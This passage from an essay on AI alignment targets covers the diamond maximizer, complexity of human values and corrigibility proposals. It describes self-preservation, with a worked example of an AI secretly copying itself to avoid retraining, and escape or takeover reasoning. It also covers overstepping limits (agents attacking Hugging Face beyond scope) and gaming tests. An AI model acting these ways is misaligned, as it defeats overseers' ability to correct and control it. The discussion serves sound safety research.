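Even if programmers used quantum mechanics from the start, there may be something more fundamental than quantum fields, which physicists have known about for less than a century. The problem would probably appear well before any new physics did, because a realistic AI couldn't model the whole world atom by atom. It would model wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. As it learned, it would find more efficient ways to represent things, including diamonds, and any of these changes could break the link between the utility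 function and the diamonds.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

The *utility rebinding* problem is how to work out what an old goal means in a new model of the world. De Blanc proposes a method for very small models and tries it on an example, so Arbital's claim that nobody has even a candidate formula is a slight exaggeration.

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

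The method looks for a function φ that matches each square in the new model with one or more squares in the old one, and a second function that goes the other way. If the match is good, the agent should be able to translate its position from either model into the other, predict the effect of a step there, and translate the answer back with little error. The two models should also predict the same observations. The agent then scores a new square *s* as U(φ(s)), the value of the old square or squares that match it.

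De Blanc's program ran ten searches from random starting points, and the table shows the best match it found. The last column applies the same match to a different goal, which isn't in his paper.

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Score if the goal was the right-hand end | Score if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
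| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end still does, but one that wanted to stand on the third square now prefers the fourth. Its designers would be happy with this if they had chosen the third square because it was next to the right-hand end, but not if they had chosen it because a charging point was three squares from the left. The method uses only the structure of the two models, which doesn't include the designers' reasons.

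De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He offers it to get other people working on the problem.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

A diamond maximizer would face a similar ambiguity if its goal was set before it knew about neutrons. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons. Carbon-14 atoms have eight, so they are heavier, but they form the same chemical bonds, and it would be unclear whether they count as carbon. The definition of diamond given earlier includes them, but only because the people who wrote it already knew about neutrons.

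Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether people should care about it a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but then they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, for example, but lack recursive language and have a smaller frontal cortex. Someone could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still not know how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" as a list of mental parts has already decided whether a chimpanzee is one, perhaps without noticing.

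So rebinding a goal can involve deciding what to value, even if it looks like a technical problem. This is a reason to doubt that a simple physical target would avoid such decisions altogether. But the two cases differ in how much the decision affects the outcome. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion on Earth is carbon-14, so an AI that did not count it would make almost exactly as much diamond.

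An AI that was unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers. The Arbital article warns that the same problem might reappear, because the AI would have to find the programmers in its new model. If its old model represented programmers as made of carbon atoms, it might look for carbon atoms and find only quantum fields. A commenter on the article doubts this, arguing that the AI must have learned what a programmer was from its perceptions and could use the same method again after its model of physics changed.

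### Aimability

AIXI and AIXI-atomic have a definite place where the goal goes, but Soares doesn't expect the first powerful AIs to have one. In the MIRI post, he says that the first minds people build will be a tangle of makeshift parts with no separate goal that the rest of the mind serves. He thinks that what such an AI ends up doing will depend on how it resolves its internal conflicts as it reflects. He adds that people often misread him as claiming that every AI will have a "goal slot" and that the challenge is to put the right goal in it.

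An AI is *aimable* if people can direct its thinking at a target they choose and it stays directed there. Soares hopes for minds that are cleanly organised around something like a goal slot, and he intended the diamond maximizer problem to draw researchers' attention to how hard such minds are to build. He thinks building them would require a mastery of how minds work that people are very unlikely to gain if they build whatever works, without preferring designs that are easier to understand and aim.

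He does expect a full superintelligence to have settled on a particular goal and to pursue it, but by then it wouldn't let anyone change that goal.

Soares is unimpressed when people respond to the diamond problem with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. Such an AI could have many other inclinations, and on reflection it might not favour diamonds over them. Soares compares this to the way evolution produced a species that invented birth control. He also argues that much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks, not genes. If AIs similarly gain many of their abilities from something other than the training that shapes their goals, those abilities could grow quickly without a matching improvement in their goals.

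The MIRI post is explicitly a clarification of this view, not an argument for it. An AI whose inclinations were mostly about diamonds might settle on wanting diamonds or something else. To show that aiming is most of the problem, Soares would need a reason to think the second outcome is much more likely, and the diamond maximizer problem doesn't provide one.

### From ideal agents to trained networks

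Researchers usually study agents with unlimited computing power because extra power should only make the problem easier. If nobody can say how to build a diamond maximizer on an unlimited computer, building one on a real computer ought to be at least as hard.

The unlimited computer weakens this argument because it creates part of the difficulty of giving AIXI a goal about diamonds. AIXI uses it to consider every possible program, which is why nobody can find the diamonds in its hypotheses. A trained neural network instead learns a limited set of concepts, often from human text and pictures, and some of them may resemble human concepts closely enough for people to find.

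Arbital itself suggests restricting an AI's hypotheses to a language in which people can see causes and categories. The AI's best model of the world might then contain a category for diamonds, which a program could find by looking for things bonded to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The article also says that ontology identification is one of the problems designers are more likely to avoid in practice, at least for an AI that follows instructions and whose representations don't change suddenly.

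One of the article's commenters goes further and calls the problem an artifact of the diamond example. In the commenter's view, diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter thinks everyone agrees that this approach won't work for human values, and says it is almost as obvious that it won't work for diamonds. The commenter reports that people at MIRI, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification, which the commenter had not seen written up. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but considers this a strange way to approach it.

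Today's language models weaken the case for the diamond problem in one respect, because they have a usable concept of diamond. They can define it, describe its crystal structure and explain how it differs from glass. But a model can have this concept without having diamonds as its goal, and the concept might change as the model becomes more capable.

The researcher John Wentworth has suggested that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, because objective facts about the world determine which concepts are useful. Soares says this would solve a big part of the problem if true, but he doesn't think it is true in the way that matters. Alex Turner relies on a similar idea in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which sketches how training might produce an AI that values diamonds without anyone defining them exactly.

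Another difference is that Turner wants an AI that makes a lot of diamonds but not necessarily as many as possible, while Soares wants one that predictably maximizes diamond however capable it becomes. Joe Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk, asks in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* whether AIs with strange motives could still be reliable enough in practice. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but agrees that relying on such AIs not to seize power would be extremely dangerous.

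If it is good enough for an AI to have roughly the intended goal, it matters much less that nobody has a method for giving it exactly that goal. The diamond problem shows that a goal can be defined exactly without anybody knowing how to give it to an AI. It doesn't show how hard it is to give a trained network a chosen goal, and still less that doing so is most of the problem. Evidence on either point would have to come from studying how trained networks acquire their goals.

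### Aiming an AI and choosing its goal

Some people accept that aiming an AI and choosing its goal are separate problems but disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about which deserves more attention. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, the blogger Roko uses "aimability" for making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. Roko complains that people use "alignment" for both, and compares this to having one name for designing car engines and designing satellite navigation.

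Roko thinks that almost all technical alignment work is about aimability, and that goalcraft is neglected partly because it has lacked a name. Roko also thinks it quite likely that Yudkowsky was wrong about how hard aiming is. If so, choosing the target would be a larger share of the remaining work, and it would make more sense to ask whether a simple target would do.

According to *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, people can work on how to aim an AI at a goal without knowing much about which goal to choose, and vice versa, because the mechanism for aiming doesn't depend much on the goal. The corridor and carbon-14 examples suggest that this is only roughly true. An AI that revises its model of the world has to decide what its goal now refers to, and a general method for deciding this can't always give the right answer without information about why people chose the goal.

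Progress on aiming may not be good news. If people could aim an AI at anything, they could aim it at something terrible, so both the best and the worst outcomes would become more likely. Leaving AIs unaimable might not be safer, because their goals wouldn't necessarily keep drifting and so prevent long-term plans. An AI can have a stable goal that nobody chose, and Soares expects this by default.

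If Soares is right, choosing diamonds as the goal wouldn't give people control of a highly capable AI, because they wouldn't know how to make it pursue diamonds. If they learned how, they would have little reason to choose diamonds, provided they could also describe a better goal.

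## Whether human values are a harder target than simple ones

Some researchers think human values are a much harder target than making diamonds because the values would take a great deal of information to write down, people disagree about them, and a complicated target gives training more chances to go wrong. Others reply that language models trained on human text now contain most of that information, so a designer only has to point to it.

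### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a device containing a small time machine that keeps resetting time until something acceptable happens. The user can't explain to it what he wants. He can only set how likely a reset is after each outcome, which makes the outcomes with the lowest chance of a reset more probable.

The user is in a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. He sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

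| Outcome | Chance without the pump | Chance that time doesn't reset | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her 20 metres away | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| An explosion throws her 100 metres | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The explosion starts out 100 times less likely than the rescue and ends up ten times more likely, because the setting is based only on distance.

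If the user rules out explosions, his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. He also wants her to be healthy, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. Each correction adds another of his judgements to the wish, and he can't tell in advance which ones will matter. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

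When a user tells an AI "Get my mother out of the building", most of what the user wants concerns what mustn't happen while the AI carries it out, as with other bounded tasks, even though the request sounds about as simple as "make diamonds". A diamond-making AI that was also acceptable to people would need many of the same corrections to its goal, or some other limit on its actions.

### How much there is to write down

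The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

Yudkowsky thinks that all the judgements a person would make have a large but finite complexity. In a 2024 note, he says his essay is about how much someone would have to get an AI to want, and that he never meant it to show that AIs couldn't predict human judgements. He also defended the thesis in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

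Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that an AI that did the right thing would need a far more complex goal than a diamond maximizer's, because the things people value don't reduce to one another. If the goal were scarcely more complex, such an AI might not be especially hard to build. For example, giving people more freedom often makes them happier, so an AI whose only goal was happiness might start by making them freer. But a powerful AI with this goal would do better to produce a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, which wouldn't involve making anyone freer.

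Even happiness is hard to specify. In Arbital's example, programmers ask for "worthwhile happiness", and the AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After they correct it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. When they explain that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good, which none of their earlier answers settles.

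Arbital gives a reason to doubt that we'll find a principle that generates all the answers, which is that most long strings can't be compressed. There are 2<sup>8000</sup> strings of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), but fewer than 2<sup>7990</sup> programs shorter than 7,990 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

This count is weak evidence about human values, because evolution and culture produced them rather than a random draw from all possible strings. The same count would make it unlikely that good reasoning about facts has a simple core, yet according to Arbital it does have one, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. The failure of past attempts to find a similar core for values, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce them to pleasure, is better evidence that they lack one.

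If values have no simple core, an AI that handles several kinds of moral problem well may fail on the next kind. Arbital advises suspicion of an AI that produces correct moral answers "from nowhere", since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. A language model's correct answers are easier to explain, because it is trained on the great deal that people have written about right and wrong.

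The thesis is only that nobody can write down a short goal that makes an AI do the right thing *without looking further at humans*. It doesn't rule out short instructions that refer to human minds, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition does, or that tell the AI to ask people when it is unsure.

One commenter on the article doubts that the complexity of the goal matters much in practice. Even if all humans were certain they wanted only diamonds, the commenter says, they still shouldn't commit irrevocably to a particular definition. Someone replies that complexity matters a lot for modest tasks. If people had a simple, reliable way to tell a good outcome from a catastrophic one, they could give an AI limited jobs and leave questions about humanity's long-term future for later.

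### Whether there is one target at all

Everyone can use the same definition of diamond, but Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that "human values" doesn't refer to one fixed target. Someone has to decide which people and which of their wishes count, find out what those people want, and then keep track as their wishes change.

The first of these tasks can be impossible to complete in a satisfactory way even with perfect information. Suppose three people are choosing what an AI should build:

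- Ana prefers a hospital to a school, and a school to a park.
- Ben prefers a school to a park, and a park to a hospital.
- Carla prefers a park to a hospital, and a hospital to a school.

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer a hospital to a school, two prefer the school to a park, and two prefer the park to the hospital. An AI told to do what most people want would have no best option, even if it knew exactly what each person wanted. Großmann cites earlier work by Eckersley that uses results from voting theory to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

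An AI could also change the values it is supposed to serve. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*. For instance, people who talk to AI systems every day may become more willing to let those systems act on their own. A system judged by whether people approve of its behaviour could then score better without behaving any differently. An AI whose goal is to make diamonds can't improve its score this way, because nothing it does changes what counts as a diamond.

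One response, which Großmann attributes to Gabriel and Keeling, is to accept that people disagree and give AI the principles they reach through a fair process. He thinks this is more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

These are good reasons to think nobody will find *the* correct statement of human values. They matter less to someone whose main worry is losing control of an AI, because Ana, Ben and Carla all want to stay alive. Yudkowsky has said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means that current methods can't reliably produce a powerful AI that won't kill everyone. He isn't talking about matching exact human values or settling moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

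Großmann also argues that nobody can generally guarantee that a complex AI will meet its target, even a clear one. He cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that checking any non-trivial alignment property over all possible inputs is computationally intractable for some neural networks and impossible for more general designs. This argument applies to diamonds as much as to human values. He accepts that narrow objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions, but an AI that can do physics, run companies and persuade people is unlikely to stay within such conditions.

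### Why errors might grow with complexity

The alignment researcher Max Harms expects the first very capable AIs to have only a crude approximation of the goal their makers intended. He thinks the gap between the intended goal and the actual one will grow exponentially with the complexity of the intended goal. He compares training to throwing darts at a board on which simple goals cover a larger area. This is one reason he prefers training an AI to accept correction, which he considers a much simpler target than human values.

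Harms doesn't derive the exponential growth, but a simple model produces something like it. Suppose a goal has *n* separate parts and training gets each one right with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting every part right is 0.99<sup>n</sup>:

| Parts in the goal | Chance that training gets them all right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

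The result depends on the parts being independent. If an AI already has a concept that combines most of them, training might get a thousand parts right or wrong together. The strongest argument that human values have become an easier target is that language models have such a concept.

### What language models already know

In 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what users meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is easier than they once thought.

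Barnett's argument is about specification. He doesn't claim that they expected AIs to be unable to understand human values. An AI that understood people's values could still lie about them or keep quiet, whereas anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer he thought was about as accurate as an average person's. He expected that developers would soon be able to use a more advanced model's answers as an adequate "human value function", which scores outcomes roughly as people would.

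As evidence that MIRI had thought this would be hard, Barnett cited a talk by Soares about the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at a task like this. He wasn't arguing that GPT-4 cared about human values, and said he was uncertain how hard it would be to make an AI care about them.

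His evidence came from using GPT-4, and he didn't measure how accurate its judgements were. Even a good score on a test of moral questions would mostly concern situations that people already know how to judge.

Language models learn early in training what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that their motives will be built from those concepts, though he accepts that a model can know what the words mean without caring about any of them. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't have made early humans want to maximize their genetic fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently.

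This is Carlsmith's judgement, and he qualifies it heavily. Researchers who look inside models often find concepts that people recognise, but he notes that these are also the easiest to find. He still thinks it quite plausible that today's models have strange motives, to the extent they have motives at all.

### Counting bits

Description length makes the disagreement more precise. Let K(target) be the length of the shortest program that picks out a target, and let K(target | M) be that length when the program can use a trained language model M, without counting M's own length. The complexity-of-value thesis is mainly about K(target), while Barnett's argument suggests that designers should look at K(target | M).

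Suppose M holds a million concepts in a numbered list. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, a program can name any of them in about 20 bits, whether the concept is "diamond" or "kindness". In the table, the figures for descriptions without the model are invented, and each value in the list of values has a 10-bit weight.

| Target | Bits without the model | Bits with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5,000 | 20 |
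| Kindness | 5,000,000 | 20 |
| Thirty human values, each with a weight | about 150,000,000 | 30 × (20 + 10) = 900 |
| A complex alien goal that M has no concept for | 5,000,000 | up to 5,000,000 |

Kindness takes a thousand times as many bits to specify as diamond without the model, but the same number once the model is available. Even the list of thirty values would then fit in a short paragraph.

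The information about kindness is still in the model, and developers already paid to put it there when they trained the model to understand language.

Human concepts may even have an advantage. An efficient code gives shorter names to more common things, using about −log<sub>2</sub>(p) bits for something that makes up a fraction p of all mentions. A concept that makes up one mention in a thousand needs about 10 bits, and one that makes up one in a billion needs about 30. Kindness comes up often in human text, so it could be easier to specify to a model trained on that text than most goals that have nothing to do with people.

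This is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the concepts in a language model and models don't keep them in numbered lists. The count also doesn't measure whether the model's concept stays accurate when an AI optimizes for it, or whether the concept influences the AI's choices.

### Whether the concept survives optimization

A commenter on Barnett's essay summed up his proposal as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Another replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would also be short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others thought this comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the details of its situation, while a built-in language model could share the AI's knowledge and check every step of a plan.

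That removes the practical problems with the phone call, but the answers still have to be right. Suppose a model scores plans correctly except for one in a million, which it wrongly scores as excellent. A person who asks about a hundred plans will probably never notice. A planner that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about a thousand of these errors, and will choose one of them if it scores higher than every good plan.

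Soares made a similar point in the discussion of Barnett's essay. He said that the difficult part of specifying values was always finding concepts that are still worth pursuing when a superintelligence optimizes for them. Answering moral questions as well as a person does, such as what to do when a woman in labour needs a lift to hospital and the car has a flat tyre, isn't enough for that. Barnett replied that if ordinary people can identify such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares doubts that people can do it directly, though he thinks careful people could find an indirect way, such as telling an AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection. He expects much worse results from giving a superintelligence a language model's imitation of human reflection as its target, because small flaws in the imitation would add up.

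A model's concept of diamond could be wrong too, and a planner could exploit the mistakes in the same way. But simple physical targets keep one advantage, which is that people can check the result. A chemist can test whether an object is diamond without relying on the model, while nobody has an equally independent test for whether a future is good.

### Understanding and caring

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that predicting what people want is different from wanting it. He said he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because the AI's preferences have to capture all of it, and representing those values correctly elsewhere in the system doesn't make the AI prefer them.

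Human values might be difficult to teach by example because "kind" and "looks kind to the person giving the rewards" can agree on every example that person is able to judge. Picking one concept out of a million takes 20 bits of information, so 20 yes-or-no examples would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining concepts. But examples on which two concepts agree can't rule out just one of them. Even after a million more, the AI couldn't tell which concept its trainers had in mind, and it could end up pursuing either. The same problem arises with "diamond" and "whatever the detector registers as diamond", although engineers can at least build a better detector.

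Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Developers can change how a model behaves, and that might be evidence that they have changed what it wants. The researcher Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether powerful AIs would care *robustly*. They would have to not also care about other things, such as making accurate predictions, want more than people's approval, and keep caring when they were optimizing much harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters.

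AI agents can recognise what people intend and still do something else. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that found agents recognised the attack was unintended and carried on. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, other agents were doing it and they should continue.

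What an agent writes doesn't always show why it acts, so this doesn't establish what the agents wanted. It does suggest that they understood the limit. The limit was also simple, and OpenAI could have stated it without any theory of human values, so giving the agents a simpler target would probably not have prevented the attack.

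## The view that an AI should be aimed at following instructions, not at an outcome

Making diamonds and helping people flourish are very different goals, but both are about how the world turns out. An AI that aims for a particular outcome has a reason to stop anyone who gets in the way, including its makers. Some researchers therefore think the safest target is deference to the people in charge, rather than diamonds or human values.

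### Why an AI with a fixed goal resists correction

Suppose an AI's goal is human flourishing, and its makers discover a mistake in how they defined it. They want to retrain the AI with a better definition. The AI's current definition scores the future at 60 if they succeed and 100 if the AI carries on unchanged. The AI estimates that secretly copying itself to another computer has a 90% chance of preventing the change.

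| Choice | Expected score by the present definition |
|---|---|
| Let the makers retrain it | 60 |
| Make a secret copy | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 |

The AI makes the copy. Its makers may be right that the new definition is better, but the AI compares the two futures using the old one. It would make the same choice if the scores were tonnes of diamond. The calculation leaves out what the AI would lose if it were caught, so a weaker AI might accept the new definition.

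Carlsmith argues that even defining an AI's goal exactly right wouldn't keep people in control. If an AI with perfect long-term values could easily take over in many different ways, it would probably do so, because leaving fallible and quarrelling humans in charge would be less likely to lead to the best future. The future might then be good, but people would have lost the ability to change it. In Müller's terms, the makers would have solved the wide control problem but not the narrow one.

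Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI whose values are good enough that people could safely let it run the future without ever correcting it. A *corrigible* AI accepts correction even though its values aren't exactly right. Carlsmith says he, Yudkowsky and Soares consider corrigible AI the better aim for now, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to build it to fail. Carlsmith also doubts that a perfectly benevolent AI dictator would be ideal, even if people knew how to make one.

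An AI that doesn't resist shutdown is easy to design if it doesn't have to be useful. Harms imagines Sleepy-Bot, an AI whose only goal is to deactivate itself. However intelligent it was, it would probably switch itself off. Adding the goal of being shut down to a more useful AI doesn't help much. Harms told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that such an AI would either shut itself down immediately or act so alarmingly that people shut it down. Designers need an AI that does its work and has no preference about whether people stop it.

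### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms calls his proposal "corrigibility as singular target", or CAST. The *principal* is the person or group in charge of the AI. A corrigible AI, as Harms describes it, keeps the principal in control even after becoming much more powerful than the principal. It makes sure the principal knows what is happening and can step in, and it looks for flaws in itself so that the principal can fix them.

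This differs from giving people what they want. In one of Harms's examples, Alice's AI knows that she eats ice cream when she is sad. On a day when she is sad, she sends it out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. An AI that aimed to satisfy Alice's preferences would buy her ice cream, but a corrigible AI wouldn't, because she hasn't asked for any. Nor would it set out to cure cancer just because it was certain that its principal wanted a cure. It would aim for the principal to be *able* to cure cancer, and wouldn't take any action with large effects until the principal had approved it.

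Earlier researchers tried to build agents that had some useful goal and were also willing to shut down. Harms thinks this was so difficult because the useful goal gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. He would leave that goal out and train the AI only to be corrigible. The AI would still do useful work, since carrying out instructions is part of leaving the principal in control.

According to *CAST*, Harms's summary of the proposal, corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that an AI wouldn't try to protect from change. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will try to keep that goal. If a corrigible AI's principal wants to change its goal, the AI has no other goal that the change would harm.

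However, training would probably not produce a perfectly corrigible AI. Harms considers one that is 99% corrigible and cares 1% about paperclips. It could escape and make paperclips, which would serve the 1% goal but go against the other 99%. When Wiblin asked which goal would prevail, Harms said there was no way to know, and called the whole project extremely dangerous.

Whether the AI stays corrigible depends on how much is at stake as well as on the percentage weight each goal gets. Suppose staying corrigible is worth 1 point and the paperclips the AI could make after escaping are worth 1,000. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, staying scores 0.99 and escaping scores 10, so the AI escapes. If the paperclips were worth 50 points, escaping would score 0.5 and the AI would stay. A small leftover desire is therefore much more dangerous if the AI never gets enough of what it desires.

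### Doing what people mean, and checking

Seth Herd makes a similar proposal in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Herd wants an AGI's only motive to be following its principal's instructions, an idea he sums up as "do what I mean and check".

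His model is a good employee. If the boss asks her to increase sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking customers from the company's other products. Even if she is sure the boss secretly wants a holiday, she doesn't clear his diary for a month without asking. She also wouldn't spend the whole budget on a plan he hadn't seen, because he couldn't then choose a different one.

An AI that follows instructions would have to learn what people mean, which is easier than learning everything they value. Herd estimates that language models already understand people's meaning more than 90% of the time, though he doesn't cite a measurement. People wouldn't have to solve ethics before switching the AI on. They could decide on the easy improvements first and take their time over the difficult ones.

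Herd suggests that the principal instruct the AI to tell the truth about itself, to check before doing anything important and to say how it would interpret various commands. The principal would repeat this as the AI became more capable, and would shut it down and redesign it if the answers were worrying. The scheme depends on the AI improving slowly. Herd thinks months or years will probably pass between roughly human and superhuman ability, and he accepts that it might be hopeless if the change were much faster.

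He suspects that with well-chosen standing instructions, his AI and Harms's would behave almost identically. Harms is less sure, because he worries that training an AI to carry out what people mean, without training it to keep them in control, could produce one that obeys every instruction while subtly manipulating the person who gives them.

### How an imperfect AI could help to correct itself

Neither proposal assumes that the first attempt at training will succeed. Both rely on the idea that an AI which is *nearly* deferential will help people to finish the job. Christiano described this as a *basin of attraction*, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from wherever it lands. The argument goes roughly like this:

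1. Training produces an AI that mostly wants what its overseer wants, with some errors.
2. The AI knows that it may contain errors, and knows that its overseer would like them gone.
3. So it reports the errors it finds and doesn't interfere when the overseer corrects them.
4. The corrected AI is more deferential than the old one, and the process repeats.

The argument fails at the third step if the goal is to make diamonds. An AI that was meant to make diamonds but wants sparkling objects may know that its overseer would consider this an error. But it has no reason to report the error or allow the correction, because the correction would be a loss by its own standard.

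So deference may have an advantage besides the simplicity Harms sees in it. People might be able to recover from a near miss, but only if somebody finds the remaining errors.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that people will stop finding errors long before they have fixed them all. It compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag are easy to notice there, and you can keep making changes until the ship passes every test. But your customer needs it to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To build such a ship, you need a theory of what storms and salt water do to ships, which lake tests can't provide.

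A simple example shows how misleading the tests could be. Suppose an AI starts with 100 flaws. Tests can detect 80 of them, and the other 20 would appear only once the AI had much more power and experience. Each round of testing removes half of the remaining detectable flaws.

| Rounds of testing | Flaws that tests can detect | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
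| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 |

After four rounds, the tests find 94% fewer flaws than at the start, but 25 of the original 100 remain. More testing will never bring the total below 20.

Machine learning may be worse than shipbuilding in this respect. The easiest way to get rid of bad behaviour is to train the AI against examples of it. The behaviour usually disappears, but engineers often can't tell whether the training removed the cause or taught the AI to pass the test. The AI's willingness to help isn't much use either, because it may be no better than its makers at guessing how it would change under conditions it has never experienced.

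*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* concludes that this way of developing AGI is almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining designs for an intelligent system and listing the faults that tests would miss, a method the essay admits may turn up too many implausible faults. It also accepts that finding and fixing each fault improves the odds a little. The ship comparison is a good reason not to treat a clean test record as proof, but it can't show how many hidden flaws a real AI would have.

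Harms credits the researcher Jeremy Gillen with convincing him that the picture of a basin leaves out a difficulty. Two AIs can be almost equally corrigible and still be built so differently that no series of small changes leads from one to the other. Harms also now expects testing to stop giving useful feedback early on unless researchers develop a much better theory of how minds work. He still considers corrigibility the most promising target.

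### A formula that went wrong

Harms also withdrew his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. His idea was to score the AI by how much power its principal had, and to measure power by how much it matters which values a person acts on. In simplified form, the score was

power = (value to the person if they act on their own values) − (value to the person if they act on someone else's)

The problem is that the AI could usually tell when it was in the first half. There, the formula drew the values behind the person's action separately from the values the person actually held, so the action and the values usually didn't match, whereas in the second half they always did.

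If obeying the action adds 10 points to the first half and an average of 0 to the second, an AI that always obeys scores 10 − 0 = 10. Another AI obeys when the action and the values don't match, but ruins everything when they do, which is worth −10 to the person. It scores higher, at 10 − (−10) = 20. Real people's actions generally match their values, so an AI that maximized this score would ruin everything.

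Harms says that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice the mistake, and that few people had checked the mathematics. The faulty formula shows that a goal people introduce as simple and safe can reward the opposite of what they intended, as with the webcam in the diamond problem, though it doesn't show that corrigibility has no good definition.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

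An AI could treat even deference as an outcome to maximize. Suppose its goal was to make sure people could always shut it down. It might take over the power grid to protect the off switch, and lock its operators in the control room so that someone could always reach the switch. People could shut this AI down, but it wouldn't be deferring to them. Herd accepts that his own target, following instructions, has the same weakness. An AI that tried to follow instructions as completely as possible might kill its principal after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it, or take over the world to be ready for any future command.

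Carlsmith avoids this by separating two ways in which an AI could care about something. It could try to bring about a world with as few lies as possible, or it could simply not lie. Suppose it has these options:

| Option | Lies now | Lies later |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a lie that prevents people from retraining it | 1 | 0 |
| Tell the truth, after which people retrain it to be less honest | 0 | 5 |

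An AI that wanted to minimize its lies would choose the first option, which involves one lie instead of five. An AI that judges actions would reject that option because it involves lying, whatever happens later. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions in the second way, by asking whether an action follows its instructions *now*, even if obeying an order to shut down means it will never follow another.

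Such an AI could still pursue long-term outcomes if asked. If it were told to make money over ten years without breaking the law, it would plan ten years ahead, but it would do so because following the instructions requires it, not because it cared about the money.

Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will tend to act as if they were maximizing one consistent utility function, because otherwise they could lose resources in a series of trades that leaves them back where they started. An AI that refuses to lie today even though this leads to five lies tomorrow doesn't fit that description well. Carlsmith replies that such an AI's preferences can be consistent at any one time, and that the theorems behind the argument don't involve time. He accepts that the AI will miss some opportunities, but says that the size of the loss is what matters, and that people who want to succeed usually have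 better things to work on than making their preferences mathematically consistent.

### How much error deference can tolerate

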